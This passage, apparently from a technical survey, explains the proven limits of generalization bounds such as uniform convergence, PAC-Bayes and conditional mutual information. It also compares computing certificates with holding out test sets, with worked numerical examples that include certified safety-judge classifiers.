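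The proof adds up the uncertainty about whether the vote is wrong on each of the $2n$ examples. An example on which an error has probability $p$ over the coin flips contributes at most $p\log_2(4/p)$ bits. A base learner makes few errors on average, so at most about $2^j\cdot2nR(n/5)$ examples can have an error probability near $2^{-j}$. For a single learner, these examples could contribute an amount proportional to $j$, which is how the factor $\ln n$ arises.

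Voting makes errors much rarer. Different coin flips determine the training data of the five base learners, so two of them err together with probability $p^2$ instead of $p$. The contribution from examples near $2^{-j}$ then shrinks like $j/2^j$, and the sum over all $j$ is finite.

This argument needs five voters because, in the worst case, a base learner is always wrong on the pairs its own training data came from. With three voters, one more error would then make the majority wrong, but with five, at least two of the other four must err, which preserves the factor $p^2$. Three voters are enough if the supersample is random instead of worst-case and the base learner has a low training error.

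Hanneke and Wang were the first to prove that evaluated CMI on pairs of examples can be of order $d$, at least when some model in the class is perfect. Their theorem does not improve any error guarantee. With its constants, it limits the vote's error only to about 4,000 times $R(n/5)$, the error already guaranteed for each base learner. The older limit $d\ln n+2$ is also smaller than the new order-$d$ limit unless $\ln n$ is in the thousands, which no realistic sample size reaches.

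The same question is still open for the CMI of the model itself. The vote is a function on all possible inputs, and its values on those inputs may reveal more about the coin flips than its errors on the $2n$ examples do.

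## What limits on these bounds have been proved?

For some learning problems, researchers have proved that every bound in a particular family is loose. They construct a learner that generalizes well and show that every bound in the family is still large for it. Each construction relies on assumptions, and most do not rule out a tight bound of some other kind.

### A linear classifier that defeats uniform convergence

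The random-label experiment ruled out useful bounds that cover every network of a given architecture. One remedy is to apply uniform convergence only to the models that training would produce from the given data source. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) showed that even this class can be too large to give a useful bound.

In their main example, the labels $y=\pm1$ are equally likely and each input has two parts. The first part reveals the label: it is $2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$ and $n$ is the number of training examples. The second part, $b$, is Gaussian noise with $D$ coordinates of variance $32/D$ each, so its squared length is about 32. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step of size 1 on each example. Its weights become $2nu$ on the first part and $\sum_jy_jb_j$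 on the noise.

Multiply the classifier's score by the true label, so that a positive result means a correct answer. For the $i$-th training example the result is

$$4+\|b_i\|^2+y_i\,b_i\cdot\sum_{j\ne i}y_jb_j.$$

The last term has mean zero and a standard deviation of about $32\sqrt{n/D}$. With 10,000 examples and 10 million noise coordinates, the standard deviation is about 1, so training examples score around 36. A new example shares no noise with the weights, so it scores around 4, with the same standard deviation. The classifier therefore makes no training errors and misclassifies about 0.004% of new examples.

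Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example gives a new sample $S'$, which is exactly as likely as the original sample $S$ because Gaussian noise is symmetric. But the classifier trained on $S$ gives each example in $S'$ a score of about $4-32=-28$, so it misclassifies all of them.

A two-sided uniform bound must limit $|R(h)-\hat R_S(h)|$ for every model in the class and every sample outside an exceptional set. At 95% confidence, this set has probability at most 5%, so for at least 90% of samples $S$, neither $S$ nor $S'$ is exceptional. Training on almost any of these samples produces a classifier with population risk near 0 but empirical risk 1 on $S'$. The bound must therefore be almost 1, whichever samples are exceptional. Nagarajan and Kolter prove this for any failure probability below one quarter.

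The margin bound for linear functions fails in the same way. The weights have length $6\sqrt n$ and the inputs have length of about 5.7, so at a margin of 32 the complexity term is about 2.1 for every $n$. More data doesn't reduce this term, because the noise from each new example makes the weights longer.

Nagarajan and Kolter also found this behaviour in a trained network. They drew points from two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to tell the spheres apart. As they increased the number of training examples from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly like $1/\sqrt n$. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The new points had the same distribution as a real sample, but the network misclassified all of them. Its decision boundary was in roughly the right place but bulged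 around each training point.

They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple at a large scale and has many tiny irregularities, which would hurt uniform convergence but not test error. The rising norm bounds on MNIST are consistent with this conjecture. When networks were trained on one example at a time, the bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$ while the test error fell like $n^{-0.43}$. With batches of 32, the bounds fell slowly, like $n^{-0.23}$, so whether they rise with $n$ depends on the training settings.

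### Which uniform bounds survive

The two-sided bound fails in the linear example because of a classifier whose empirical risk is far above its population risk. A certificate only has to rule out a population risk far above the empirical risk, so this classifier is not a problem for it. A one-sided bound on $R(h)-\hat R_S(h)$ holds easily here, because nearly every classifier that training returns has a tiny population risk. Nagarajan and Kolter say that their theorem does not cover one-sided bounds, but that the existing techniques control both sides and making any of them purely one-sided is not trivial.

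The binary KL divergence in PAC-Bayes bounds limits how far the empirical risk can be from the population risk in either direction. Nagarajan and Kolter show that one standard way of converting such a bound from a noisy network to the trained one gives a bound of at least about $e^{-3/2}\approx0.22$ in the linear example. This is far above the true error but below the 0.5 error of guessing, so the theorem does not prove these bounds vacuous. It also does not apply to certificates for the noisy network itself, such as those of Dziugaite and Roy.

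A second way to avoid this problem is to restrict the class using the sample. In 2020, Lijia Zhou, Danica Sutherland and Nathan Srebro studied a noisy linear regression problem where the shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly is known to predict well. They showed that two-sided uniform convergence cannot explain this, but that uniform convergence over only the short vectors with zero training error can. The same restriction works in the linear example, because the classifier trained on $S$ has 100% training error on $S'$ and is therefore excluded from the class. The limit on length is still necessary in general, since a lookup table also has zero training error.

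Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, instead apply uniform convergence to a *surrogate*, a second model $Q$ that resembles the learned model $h$ but depends less on the sample. The surrogate exists only in the analysis. The average gap splits into

$$\mathbb E[R(h)-R(Q)]+\mathbb E[R(Q)-\hat R_S(Q)]+\mathbb E[\hat R_S(Q)-\hat R_S(h)].$$

Uniform convergence only has to control the middle term. In the linear example, removing the noise weights gives a surrogate that is the same classifier for every sample, so its gap is easy to bound. But this surrogate makes no errors, so the first term is the entire population risk of $h$, which still has to be bounded another way.

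Their own example avoids this difficulty. Inputs are strings of, say, 100 random bits, and the label indicates whether at most half of the bits are 1. The learner errs only on the opposites of its training inputs, formed by flipping every bit. With 1,000 examples its population risk is below $10^{-27}$, yet two-sided uniform convergence fails because a sample made of these opposites, on which the learner is always wrong, is as likely as the original.

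The surrogate is made by discarding the first 20 bits of each training input, redrawing them at random along with the labels they imply, and retraining. This gives a distribution over classifiers whose average population risk equals that of the original learner, so the first term is zero. The surrogate rarely errs on the sample of opposites, because an error would require the redrawn bits to match the discarded ones, which has probability $2^{-20}$. Uniform convergence now works, and the formula of Negrea and colleagues bounds the average gap by about 1.4%.

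The formula is useful only if the surrogate forgets some, but not all, of the training data. If it forgets everything, its empirical risk equals the population risk on average and the formula becomes a tautology. A surrogate that forgets nothing is just the original model, whose generalization error still has to be bounded.

In linear regression with noisy labels, the surrogate is the predictor the same method would have learned from noise-free labels. The real predictor has zero training error, but every predictor's population risk is at least the noise variance, $\sigma^2$, so the gap cannot vanish. The surrogate has a training error of about $\sigma^2$ on the noisy labels, and its gap vanishes under conditions that Bartlett and others found in 2019. A separate calculation shows that the extra error from fitting the noise also vanishes.

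These results counter the claim that uniform convergence cannot help explain such learners. However, they don't certify the error of a particular trained predictor, because they hold only on average over samples, and choosing the surrogate in both examples requires knowing a great deal about the distribution.

### Same sample, same model, different error

The next limit applies to any bound that depends only on the sample $S$ and the learned model $h$, however it is proved. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) calls a class of models *estimable* if some function of $S$ and $h$ is close to the population risk of $h$ for every algorithm and every distribution that some model in the class labels perfectly. The paper proves that a class of VC dimension $d$ is not estimable to within about $1/8$ from $d/2$ or fewer examples.

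The proof compares two learners. Suppose the class shatters a set of 100,000 photographs, each labeled by a coin flip. The sample is 50,000 random draws from this set, and because some draws repeat, it contains about 39,300 different photographs.

- The first learner has a lucky bias: it returns the true labeling whenever that labeling fits the sample, which it always does. Its population risk is 0.
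- The second learner picks at random among all labelings that fit the sample. It is wrong on about half of the photographs it has not seen, so its population risk is about 0.30.

Someone who sees only $S$ and $h$ cannot tell which learner produced the model. In both cases, $h$ agrees with the sample and its labels on the remaining photographs are fresh coin flips. An estimate therefore has the same distribution in both cases, although the correct answer is 0 in one and 0.30 in the other. If the estimate is below 0.15 at least half the time, it is too low for the second learner at least half the time. Otherwise it is too high for the first. (The figure of $1/8$ in the theorem comes from a simpler count that ignores repeats.)

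A certificate is even more constrained than an estimate. If it is valid at 95% confidence for every algorithm, it must be at least about 0.30 on 95% of samples for the second learner. It is then equally high for the first learner, even though that learner's true error is zero. A held-out bound avoids this limit because it uses examples that the learner never saw.

A bound may still be tight on a particular dataset. The argument averages over all $2^{100{,}000}$ ways to label the photographs, and almost none of these labelings have any structure. With 50,000 examples, the Occam bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 for any model that can be described in 1,438 bits or fewer. Fewer than one labeling in $2^{98{,}000}$ can be described that briefly, but the labels people give to photographs may be close to one that can.

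Gastpar and colleagues likewise note that their theorem "does not imply that any specific bound is not tight" for a specific algorithm and distribution. They conclude that anyone proposing a bound for large networks should state the distributions or algorithms for which it will be tight. The MNIST certificates of Dziugaite and Roy, for instance, are informative only if training finds a flat solution near the initial weights.

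Stating such conditions would help explain why a bound works, but a user does not need to verify them, because the certificate is valid whether or not they hold. But if the certificate is large, the user cannot tell whether the network generalizes badly or the bound is loose. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that one could reasonably consider tightness for *all* distributions unimportant, since one can check empirically how tight a bound is for a trained model.

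### Bounds that know the algorithm

The two learners in the proof were different algorithms, so an estimator that depends on the algorithm could give them different estimates. This makes some algorithms easy to assess. For example, if an algorithm always returns the same model, its empirical risk is a good estimate of its true risk by Hoeffding's inequality. But Gastpar and colleagues show that no algorithm can both learn well in certain rich classes and have a tight bound for every distribution.

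The main example uses *parity functions*. A parity function looks at a fixed subset of the input's $d$ bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learner that returns a parity has a population risk of either 0 or $1/2$.

Fewer than $d$ examples do not identify the right parity, so the learner must prefer some parities over others. Suppose it prefers the $2^n$ parities that use only bits 2 to $n+1$. Adding the first bit to each one gives a second group of the same size. Bits 2 to $n+1$ of the $n$ training inputs form a square table. With a probability of at least 28.8%, this table is invertible modulo 2, and then exactly one parity from each group fits the sample, whatever the labels are.

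The learner returns the one it prefers, so its error is 0 if the truth came from the preferred group and $1/2$ if it came from the rival group. The sample has the same distribution in both cases, so even an estimator with a complete description of the algorithm gives the same estimate and is off by at least $1/4$ in one of them. When the two groups are equally likely, this happens with probability at least 14%, the figure Gastpar and colleagues prove for learners with this type of preference. They raise it to 32% for deterministic learners and at least six examples.

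The limit is stronger with more labels. For the analogous functions with 11 possible labels, any estimate is off by about 0.45 at least 40% of the time. Each learner's error in this case is either 0 or about 0.91, so choosing between those two values at random would do nearly as well as any estimate.

Learning parities is very different from classifying photographs, and most parities are very hard to learn with ordinary training. Gastpar and colleagues point out that neural networks can represent parities and that stochastic gradient descent provably learns suitable subsets of them with certain specially designed architectures. The theorem therefore applies to some networks, but it is less clear whether it explains loose bounds for ordinary image classifiers.

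Uniform stability is the best-known property of an algorithm that guarantees tight bounds for all distributions. Its constant $\gamma$ directly bounds the average generalization gap. For individual samples of $n$ examples, with losses between 0 and 1, the classical bound is of order $(\gamma+1/n)\sqrt n$, which is useless when $\gamma$ is $1/\sqrt n$ or more. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrak, 2018) improved this to order $\sqrt{\gamma+1/n}$, and later work improved it to $\gamma+1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithms. For $\gamma=0.01$ and $n=10{,}000$, the three bounds are 1.01, 0.10 and 0.02, ignoring constants and logarithms.

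Liu and Lu (2020) proved in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* that the last of these bounds is the best possible in general, up to logarithmic factors. The $1/\sqrt n$ term is needed even when $\gamma=0$, because the average loss of a fixed model varies by that much from sample to sample.

The empirical risk of a very stable algorithm is a good estimate of its population risk for every distribution, so no such algorithm can have the preference for parities described above. In a 2024 follow-up, Gastpar, Nachum, Shafer and Weinberger showed more generally that algorithms with sufficiently stable losses have tight bounds, while certain biases that make an algorithm unstable rule them out. They relate the existence of a tight bound to how much the population risk still varies once the sample is known. In the parity example, the population risk given the sample is 0 or $1/2$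 with equal probability, so its standard deviation is $1/4$.

### Thresholds and PAC-Bayes

PAC-Bayes and mutual-information bounds can fail on problems where uniform convergence works well. The simplest such problem is learning a threshold on a line, where the class of thresholds has VC dimension 1.

Suppose there are $N$ possible thresholds and a fixed prior over them. At least one threshold has a prior probability of at most $1/N$. Choose a distribution with two equally likely inputs, one immediately on each side of this threshold. Every other threshold misclassifies one of them, so an accurate posterior must put nearly all its weight on this threshold. Its KL divergence from the prior is therefore at least roughly $\ln N$, which grows without limit as $N$ increases.

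A prior that depends on the distribution would solve this case, because it could favour the right threshold. Livni and Moran proved in 2020 that such priors are not enough in general. For every learning algorithm, there is a distribution that some threshold classifies perfectly, but on which the algorithm's posterior has either a high error or a large KL divergence from every prior. The KL divergence needed for accuracy grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

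The proof uses Ramsey theory, which guarantees regular patterns in any large enough structure. A huge set of inputs always contains a large subset on which the learner's prediction depends almost entirely on how the new input ranks among the training inputs. The probability of predicting 1 is then nearly constant between one training input and the next. An accurate learner must switch from predicting 1 to predicting 0 somewhere, so this probability must jump at a training input. The output therefore reveals the position of a training example, which no prior independent of the sample can predict.

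Mutual information is the average KL divergence from the best possible prior, so it is unbounded too. Bassily and others had already shown this in 2018 for learners that return a threshold with no training errors. But they also showed that every class of finite VC dimension has a learner that makes no training errors and reveals little about its training data, provided it knows the distribution of the inputs.

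The obstacle matters little on a real computer. With 64-bit numbers there are at most $2^{64}$ thresholds, so a uniform prior gives a KL divergence of at most 44.4 nats. If a threshold makes no errors on 1,000 examples, the Seeger–Langford bound then puts its true error rate at no more than 5.0%, with 95% confidence.

Other data-dependent bounds also avoid the problem in principle. The largest training input with label 1 is enough to define a threshold, so it is a compression set of size one. Given the supersample, there are at most $2n+1$ possible models, one for each input and one for the case where no training input has label 1. The CMI is therefore at most $\ln(2n+1)$, or 7.6 nats for 1,000 examples, which limits the average error to 1.1%. A PAC-Bayes prior trained on half of the sample also works, but the result is a held-out bound.

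### What accurate learners have to reveal

The best-studied limits of CMI concern *stochastic convex optimization*, where the learner chooses a vector $\theta$, here of length at most 1, to minimize an average loss that is convex in $\theta$. The *excess risk* of $\theta$ is its population risk minus the lowest possible population risk.

In 2023, Livni proved for a quadratic problem that every accurate learner's model must have substantial mutual information with the sample. Also in 2023, Haghifam and others constructed a convex problem on which gradient descent generalizes but bounds based on evaluated conditional mutual information (CMI) do not shrink as the sample grows. In 2024, Attias, Dziugaite and others extended the result to the CMI of every learner that is accurate with high probability, showing that an excess risk of $\varepsilon$ requires CMI of order at least $1/\varepsilon^2$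 for one type of loss and $1/\varepsilon$ for another. The number of examples needed to learn is of the same order in each case, so when the sample is no larger than necessary, the model contains a constant fraction of a bit of information about each training example.

These results left open whether bounds based on losses could avoid the problem, since losses can reveal much less than the model does. Yueksel (2026), in *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information*, shows that even the differences between the two losses in each pair can reveal order $n$ bits in total. The main theorems have computer-checked proofs in Lean.

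The simplest case is *ridge* regularization, which adds a penalty on the squared length of $\theta$. Each example $z$ is a vector of $d$ random signs divided by $\sqrt d$, so it has length 1, and the loss is

$$\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2-\theta\cdot z.$$

The learner that minimizes the average training loss returns the mean of the training examples, $\bar z$. If all signs are fair coin flips, its expected excess risk is $1/(2n)$ and its expected generalization gap is $1/n$.

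Take one pair from the supersample and subtract the loss on the training example from the loss on the ghost example. The penalty cancels, leaving

$$\bar z\cdot z_{\text{train}}-\bar z\cdot z_{\text{ghost}}.$$

The training example is part of the mean, and this contributes exactly $1/n$ to the first product. The rest of the difference comes from products of unrelated random vectors and has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2/(nd)}$. With 1,000 examples in 64,000 dimensions, the difference is $0.001$ give or take $0.00018$. An observer who sees both losses can therefore guess that the example with the lower loss is the training example, and will almost always be right. The 1,000 differences together reveal nearly 1,000 bits.

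The losses vary over a range of 2, so the bound for loss differences, scaled to that range, is

$$2\sqrt{2\ln2}\approx2.35.$$

The true gap is 0.001. In Yueksel's measurements, which also allowed biased signs, the differences revealed about 0.9 bits per pair at every sample size from 50 to 3,000. For ridge, a lower limit on the scaled bound stayed between 2.09 and 2.15, which was 128 times the gap at the smallest sample size and 6,290 times the gap at the largest.

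The general theorem covers linear predictors with logistic and similar losses. It applies to every learner that returns a vector of length at most 1 and is accurate on every distribution in a family of distributions of random signs, when the sample size is the smallest that allows this accuracy. For at least one distribution in the family, the loss differences contain order $n$ bits of information. Yet the generalization gap of any learner that returns such a vector is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$, and for ridge it is about $1/n$.

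The proof shows why an accurate learner must reveal information about its sample. To be accurate on an unknown distribution, the learner must output a $\theta$ that aligns with the distribution's mean. Since it can estimate the mean only from its training examples, $\theta$ also aligns more with those examples than with fresh ones. The theorem needs a family of distributions because a learner built for one known distribution could return the best $\theta$ without looking at the sample, and so would reveal nothing about it.

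In the ridge example, the useful part of each difference is about $\sqrt{d/(2n)}$ times as large as its random variation, so each pair provides little information when there are far fewer dimensions than examples. Yueksel proves that order $n$ bits at this resolution require at least order $n$ dimensions, up to a logarithmic factor.

The bound fails here because it allows for loss differences as large as 2, when typical values are near 0.001. Using the mean square of the differences in place of the range lowers the bound in the ridge example from 2.35 to about 0.0012. But the information then does not improve the result, because the root mean square of the differences, 0.00102, already bounds the average gap.

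Adding Gaussian noise to the differences also removes most of the information. In the ridge example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.005, ten times the excess risk, reduces the total information from nearly 1,000 bits to about 29. In general, noise with standard deviation $\tau$ leaves on the order of $n/(1+(\tau/\varepsilon)^2)$ bits in the worst case over the family. With noise as large as the range of the differences, the information bound shrinks to order $\varepsilon$, which is the correct order for the gap, though Yueksel notes that a direct argument that doesn't use information does at least as well.

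Symmetrization, the argument behind Rademacher complexity, bounds the gap to order $1/\sqrt n$. Uniform convergence therefore gives a useful guarantee for these short linear predictors, while the range-scaled information bound is vacuous. In Nagarajan and Kolter's example, by contrast, the weights grow with the sample and uniform convergence fails.

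## When is a bound worth computing instead of holding out a test set?

A generalization bound can certify the error of one model, rank several models, or help explain why a learning method works. A certificate has to be valid and low. A ranking needs neither property, and a formula that is always a thousand times too large can still rank models correctly. Valid certificates don't guarantee a correct ranking. An explanation has to identify what the good performance depends on. Held-out data can certify and rank models but cannot explain why they generalize.

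### Certifying one model

A fair comparison between computing a bound and holding out a test set gives both methods the same total number of labelled examples. Holding some out leaves fewer for training, which should hurt most when data are scarce, so bounds computed from the training data are most likely to be the better choice on small samples.

Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, compared PAC-Bayes and test-set bounds on datasets of 30 to 60 examples. They generated simple two-class problems with one-dimensional inputs and used 80,000 of them to tune a separate learning algorithm for each type of bound, making its certificates as low as possible. For PAC-Bayes, they tuned the prior and, in one version, the form of the bound. On 1,024 new problems, the lowest certificates still came from a test-set bound, which used 40% of the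 examples for training and the rest for exact binomial inversion. The best PAC-Bayes certificates were slightly lower than those from the *Chernoff* test-set bound, which replaces the exact binomial calculation with $\mathrm{kl}(\hat R\|R)\le\ln(1/\delta)/n$.

However, with so few examples, the classifier with the lowest certificate had roughly twice the true error of the PAC-Bayes classifier, which had learned from all the examples and was the most accurate.

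Part of the disadvantage of PAC-Bayes comes from its proof. Foong and colleagues show that the usual argument, whichever convex function it uses to compare empirical and true risk, cannot on average give a tighter bound than Seeger–Langford with the $\ln(2\sqrt n)$ term removed. When the posterior equals the prior, that limit is the Chernoff bound. Suppose a classifier fixed in advance makes one error on 18 examples. At 90% confidence, the exact binomial upper bound on its error rate is 19.9%, the Chernoff bound is 24.4%, and the full Seeger–Langford bound is 34.7%. These differences shrink as the sample grows.

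Lamb and colleagues made a similar comparison for their safety judges. They held out between 0.1% and 50% of the training data and compared the resulting Chernoff bound with PAC-Bayes certificates that used all the training data. With very small held-out sets, the PAC-Bayes certificates were up to 27 points lower. The Chernoff bound became lower when about 10% of the data was held out on the two smallest benchmarks (79 and 134 examples) and 1% on Aegis (290 examples). On BeaverTails, the two stayed within 3 points of each other.

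A held-out bound also works for judges with long updates, which were the most accurate, so it may be tighter even on small benchmarks. Lamb and colleagues see the main benefit of their certificates there, because a competitive held-out bound takes a substantial share of the data. On Egida, standard LoRA has test errors of 8.7% to 11.2%. If training on 713 examples instead of 792 leaves the error near 10%, then 8 errors on the other 79 give an exact certificate of 17.5%, compared with 36.0% for the lowest certificate for a compact update. On BeaverTails, holding out 10,000 of the 300,567 examples would certify a standard LoRA judge with 14.1% error at about 14.7%, compared with 16.9% for the best compact judge.

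### Ranking models

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran the first large study of whether the quantities in generalization bounds rank networks correctly. They trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), learning rate, depth, width, optimizer and weight decay. They stopped training each network at the same low training loss. Including repeats and a second dataset, they trained more than 10,000 networks, and they tested over 40 measures.

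Jiang and colleagues scored each measure with Kendall's $\tau$, the fraction of pairs of networks that it ranks correctly minus the fraction it ranks wrongly. A score of 0.5 means that 75% of pairs are in the right order. The overall score can mislead, because a measure that only detected depth would score 0.36. They therefore also compared networks that differed in a single setting, and averaged the scores over the seven settings. The measure that only detected depth would score just 0.11 on this controlled average.

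| Measure | All pairs | Controlled average | Only dropout changes | Only depth changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.76 | −0.91 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 | 0 | −0.91 |
| Distance from initial weights | −0.26 | −0.34 | −0.83 | 0.53 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 | −0.08 | 0.55 |
| Sharpness, scaled to each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
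| True gap plus random error of 2 points | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The spectral-norm bound ranked most pairs of networks in the wrong order. Deeper networks had smaller gaps but larger bounds, and more dropout usually reduced the gap while increasing the norms. The path norm, which combines the products of weights along every path through the network, did much better. The best measure in the table was *sharpness*, which depends on how far the weights must move in the worst direction before the training error reaches 10%. PAC-Bayes bounds use random noise instead of the worst direction, and the version in the table failed on networks that differed only in dropout.

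Measuring an error rate of 15% with a standard error of 2 points, the noise in the last row, takes about 320 test images. Sharpness therefore ranked networks about as well as a few hundred test images would when only one setting changed, but it did clearly worse over all pairs. Test images would rank the networks even better if every network were tested on the same ones, because some of the noise would cancel.

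A measure that predicts well on average can also fail completely under some conditions. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) reports 1.6 million ranking evaluations of 24 measures derived from those of Jiang and colleagues. Every measure had at least one set of training conditions under which it always predicted the wrong direction of change. No measure was robust across both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, although some were fairly reliable in 90% of the conditions on SVHN alone. *Position* (2025) calls many generalization measures for deep learning "fragile" in its full title.

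Other work found measures that track changes in the data better than changes in the training settings. Valle-Pérez and Louis tested a PAC-Bayes bound based on the probability that a network drawn from the prior would fit the whole training set. Across 19 architectures and five image datasets, the bound tracked how error changed with the difficulty of the data, the architecture and the size of the training set. It did not capture the effects of network width or optimizer choice, and Valle-Pérez and Louis describe the evidence that it is rigorous and efficient to compute as promising but inconclusive. The estimability theorems of Gastpar and colleagues are a reason not to expect any measure to work for every algorithm and every source of data.

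### Explaining why learning works

The title of Lotfi and colleagues' 2022 paper claims that their compression bounds are tight enough to "explain generalization". They argue that a network's short description and low training error together imply a low population risk, so nothing else is needed to account for it. Their experiments with scrambled pixels and labels support this argument, because networks were harder to compress when the structure in the data was destroyed.

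The opposing view is that such a bound certifies only the compressed model. Jiang and colleagues add that if a bound is vacuous, meaning it limits the error only to some value above 100%, proving it is no evidence that the quantity in the bound controls the error. Bounds for ordinary networks are still vacuous because the networks' own descriptions are far too long.

Lamb and colleagues argue that their certificates for safety judges reveal more than held-out bounds do, because the certificates rise with description length while a held-out bound gives equally accurate judges the same guarantee. The certificates rise with length because the formula includes length, but the longer updates had lower measured errors. Standard LoRA updates were more than a thousand times longer than the compact ones and had lower test errors for every judge on every benchmark. A short description was enough to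 guarantee that a judge would generalize, but judges with long descriptions generalized too.

A tight compression bound explains why a particular compressed model does about as well on new data as on its training data. It does not explain why such a short description can fit the data, which depends on the data's structure, or why training produces it. Drawing any conclusion about the original network also requires showing that it behaves like the compressed one.

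### Bounding a model through a simpler one

Bazinet and colleagues measure that similarity directly. Let $f$ be the network of interest and $h$ a simpler *surrogate* that has a good certificate of its own. If $f$ is wrong on an example, then either $h$ is wrong too or the two give different answers. Therefore

$$R(f)\le R(h)+\Pr[f(x)\ne h(x)].$$

Estimating the last term takes no labels, only new inputs. If the models disagree on $k$ of $m$ inputs that played no part in training either of them, the number of disagreements follows a binomial distribution, and exact inversion gives

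$$R(f)\le R(h)+\overline{\mathrm{Bin}}(k,m,\delta).$$

Here $\overline{\mathrm{Bin}}(k,m,\delta)$ is the exact held-out limit, applied to disagreements instead of errors. Replacing $R(h)$ with its certificate completes the bound, which fails with probability at most the sum of the two failure probabilities. The network $f$ can have any architecture and be trained by any method.

Bazinet and colleagues applied this to a convolutional network on MNIST with a test error of 0.50% and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with a test error of 5.84%. They set aside 10,800 and 9,000 training images, respectively, to measure disagreement without using the labels. The table gives the certified error of the original networks in percent, at 99% confidence.

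| How the surrogate gets its certificate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on a random subset, testing on the rest | 1.79 | 17.36 |
| Short description | 3.45 | 35.06 |
| Pick-to-Learn | 3.90 | 57.13 |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.83 | 28.13 |
| Best non-random subset | 21.50 | 81.72 |

The best results come from a held-out bound. A surrogate is trained on a random subset of the labelled images, and the rest serve as its test set. If the images used to measure disagreement had kept their labels, testing the original networks directly on them would have given certificates of about 0.7% and 6.4%. The method is therefore useful when new inputs are easy to collect but hard to label.

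The sum is also loose because it can count the same mistake twice, once in the surrogate's certificate and again in the disagreement. An accurate network disagrees with a weaker surrogate mostly where the surrogate is wrong. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate with a short description has a test error of 14.95% and a certificate of 20.15%, and disagreement adds another 14.91 points to the network's certificate. The more accurate network therefore gets the higher certificate, so someone who only needs a low certified error is better off deploying the surrogate.

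Bazinet and colleagues tested models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, and trained the surrogate to imitate the target on the unlabelled reviews. The disagreement bound then has to hold for every possible surrogate at once, so the description length is counted twice. They certified a Huber loss, which is computed from the predicted probabilities and ranges from 0 to 0.18 here. The certificate was 0.059 for DistilBERT, a small language model with a test loss of 0.012, and 0.152 for GPT-2, which had a test loss of 0.010. Predicting 50% for every review would score 0.08, so the GPT-2 certificate is uninformative by that standard, although they call both non-vacuous. They also report certified error rates below 50% for both models.

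Comparing two versions of the same model avoids most of these problems. When Bazinet and colleagues rounded the weights of the Amazon models to 4 bits, they bounded the disagreement with the originals at about 2%. An operator could use such a result to show, without labels, that a cheaper version loses at most about 2 points of accuracy, even if neither version has a useful certificate.

### What can make a certificate false

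Every certificate assumes that the examples are drawn independently from the same source as the data the model will be used on. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, gives ordinary examples of this assumption failing: tastes in films change, slang comes and goes, and a hospital replaces an imaging device. Suppose a model has a certified error of 5%, and a new scanner that produces 10% of the images raises its error on them to 50%. The overall error could then be 9.5%. A held-out set from the old source would not reveal this increase either. As Lyle notes, cross-validation does not detect shifts that the developer did not anticipate and include.

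If the source changes but a safety judge does not, Lamb and colleagues say that renewing the judge's certificate takes one pass over a labelled sample from the new source. Because that sample had no influence on the judge, it is a test set, and the held-out bound applies without a description-length term.

Dependence between examples in the sample is just as harmful. If 1,000 examples are 100 originals with nine near-copies each, the error bound for a model that makes no errors on them is about 3%, not 0.3%. A random split would also put copies of training examples into the test set, so each group of copies has to go entirely into either the training set or the test set.

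The loss must also have a known range. Smoothing the predictions can cap an unbounded loss, as in work on language models, but the bound then applies only to the smoothed model.

With pretrained models, the hardest condition to check is that the prior or decoder was built without the sample. Suppose a base model's training text included all 792 Egida examples with their labels, and the model memorized them. An update described by a single bit would have no training errors, and the formula of Lamb and colleagues would certify an error of at most about 1%, whatever the error on new examples. A test set split at random from the same benchmark would also show no errors. Partial contamination distorts the result less. If the model has memorized a tenth of the examples and errs on 20% of the others, its measured error is 18%. Both methods avoid the problem if they use examples written after the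 base model's training ended, or private examples that never leaked.

Finally, the bound has to allow for every choice made after seeing the data. Suppose someone computes 20 certificates at 95% confidence, each from a different random split into training and test data, and reports the lowest. Each can fail with probability 5%, so if the failures were independent, at least one would be false 64% of the time. Adding $\ln20$, or about 3 nats, to the confidence term corrects for this selection. Unrecorded choices are more dangerous, such as deleting "bad" examples after seeing which ones the model gets wrong.

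### A decision with 1,000 labelled examples

Suppose a company has 1,000 labelled examples of a two-class task, drawn independently from the same source as the data its model will face. It expects an error of about 10% and wants a guarantee on the model's error at 95% confidence. It can hold out some examples, or train on all 1,000 and use a description-length bound. The next table gives the held-out certificate and the longest description for which the description-length bound would give an equally tight guarantee. Both columns assume a measured error of 10% and use exact binomial inversion.

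| Held out | Left for training | Held-out certificate | Longest competitive description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 950 | 19.9% | 51 bits |
| 100 | 900 | 16.4% | 23 bits |
| 200 | 800 | 14.2% | 10 bits |
| 300 | 700 | 13.3% | 6 bits |

For Llama Guard 3 8B, the shared-scale update of Lamb and colleagues can be encoded in 91 bits. If it were trained on all 1,000 examples and had 10% training error, the upper bound on its true error would be 23.8%. Holding out 30 examples and finding three errors gives almost the same upper bound, 23.9%. Computing the bound instead of holding out a test set would therefore free only about 30 examples for training, and the update would have to be tiny.

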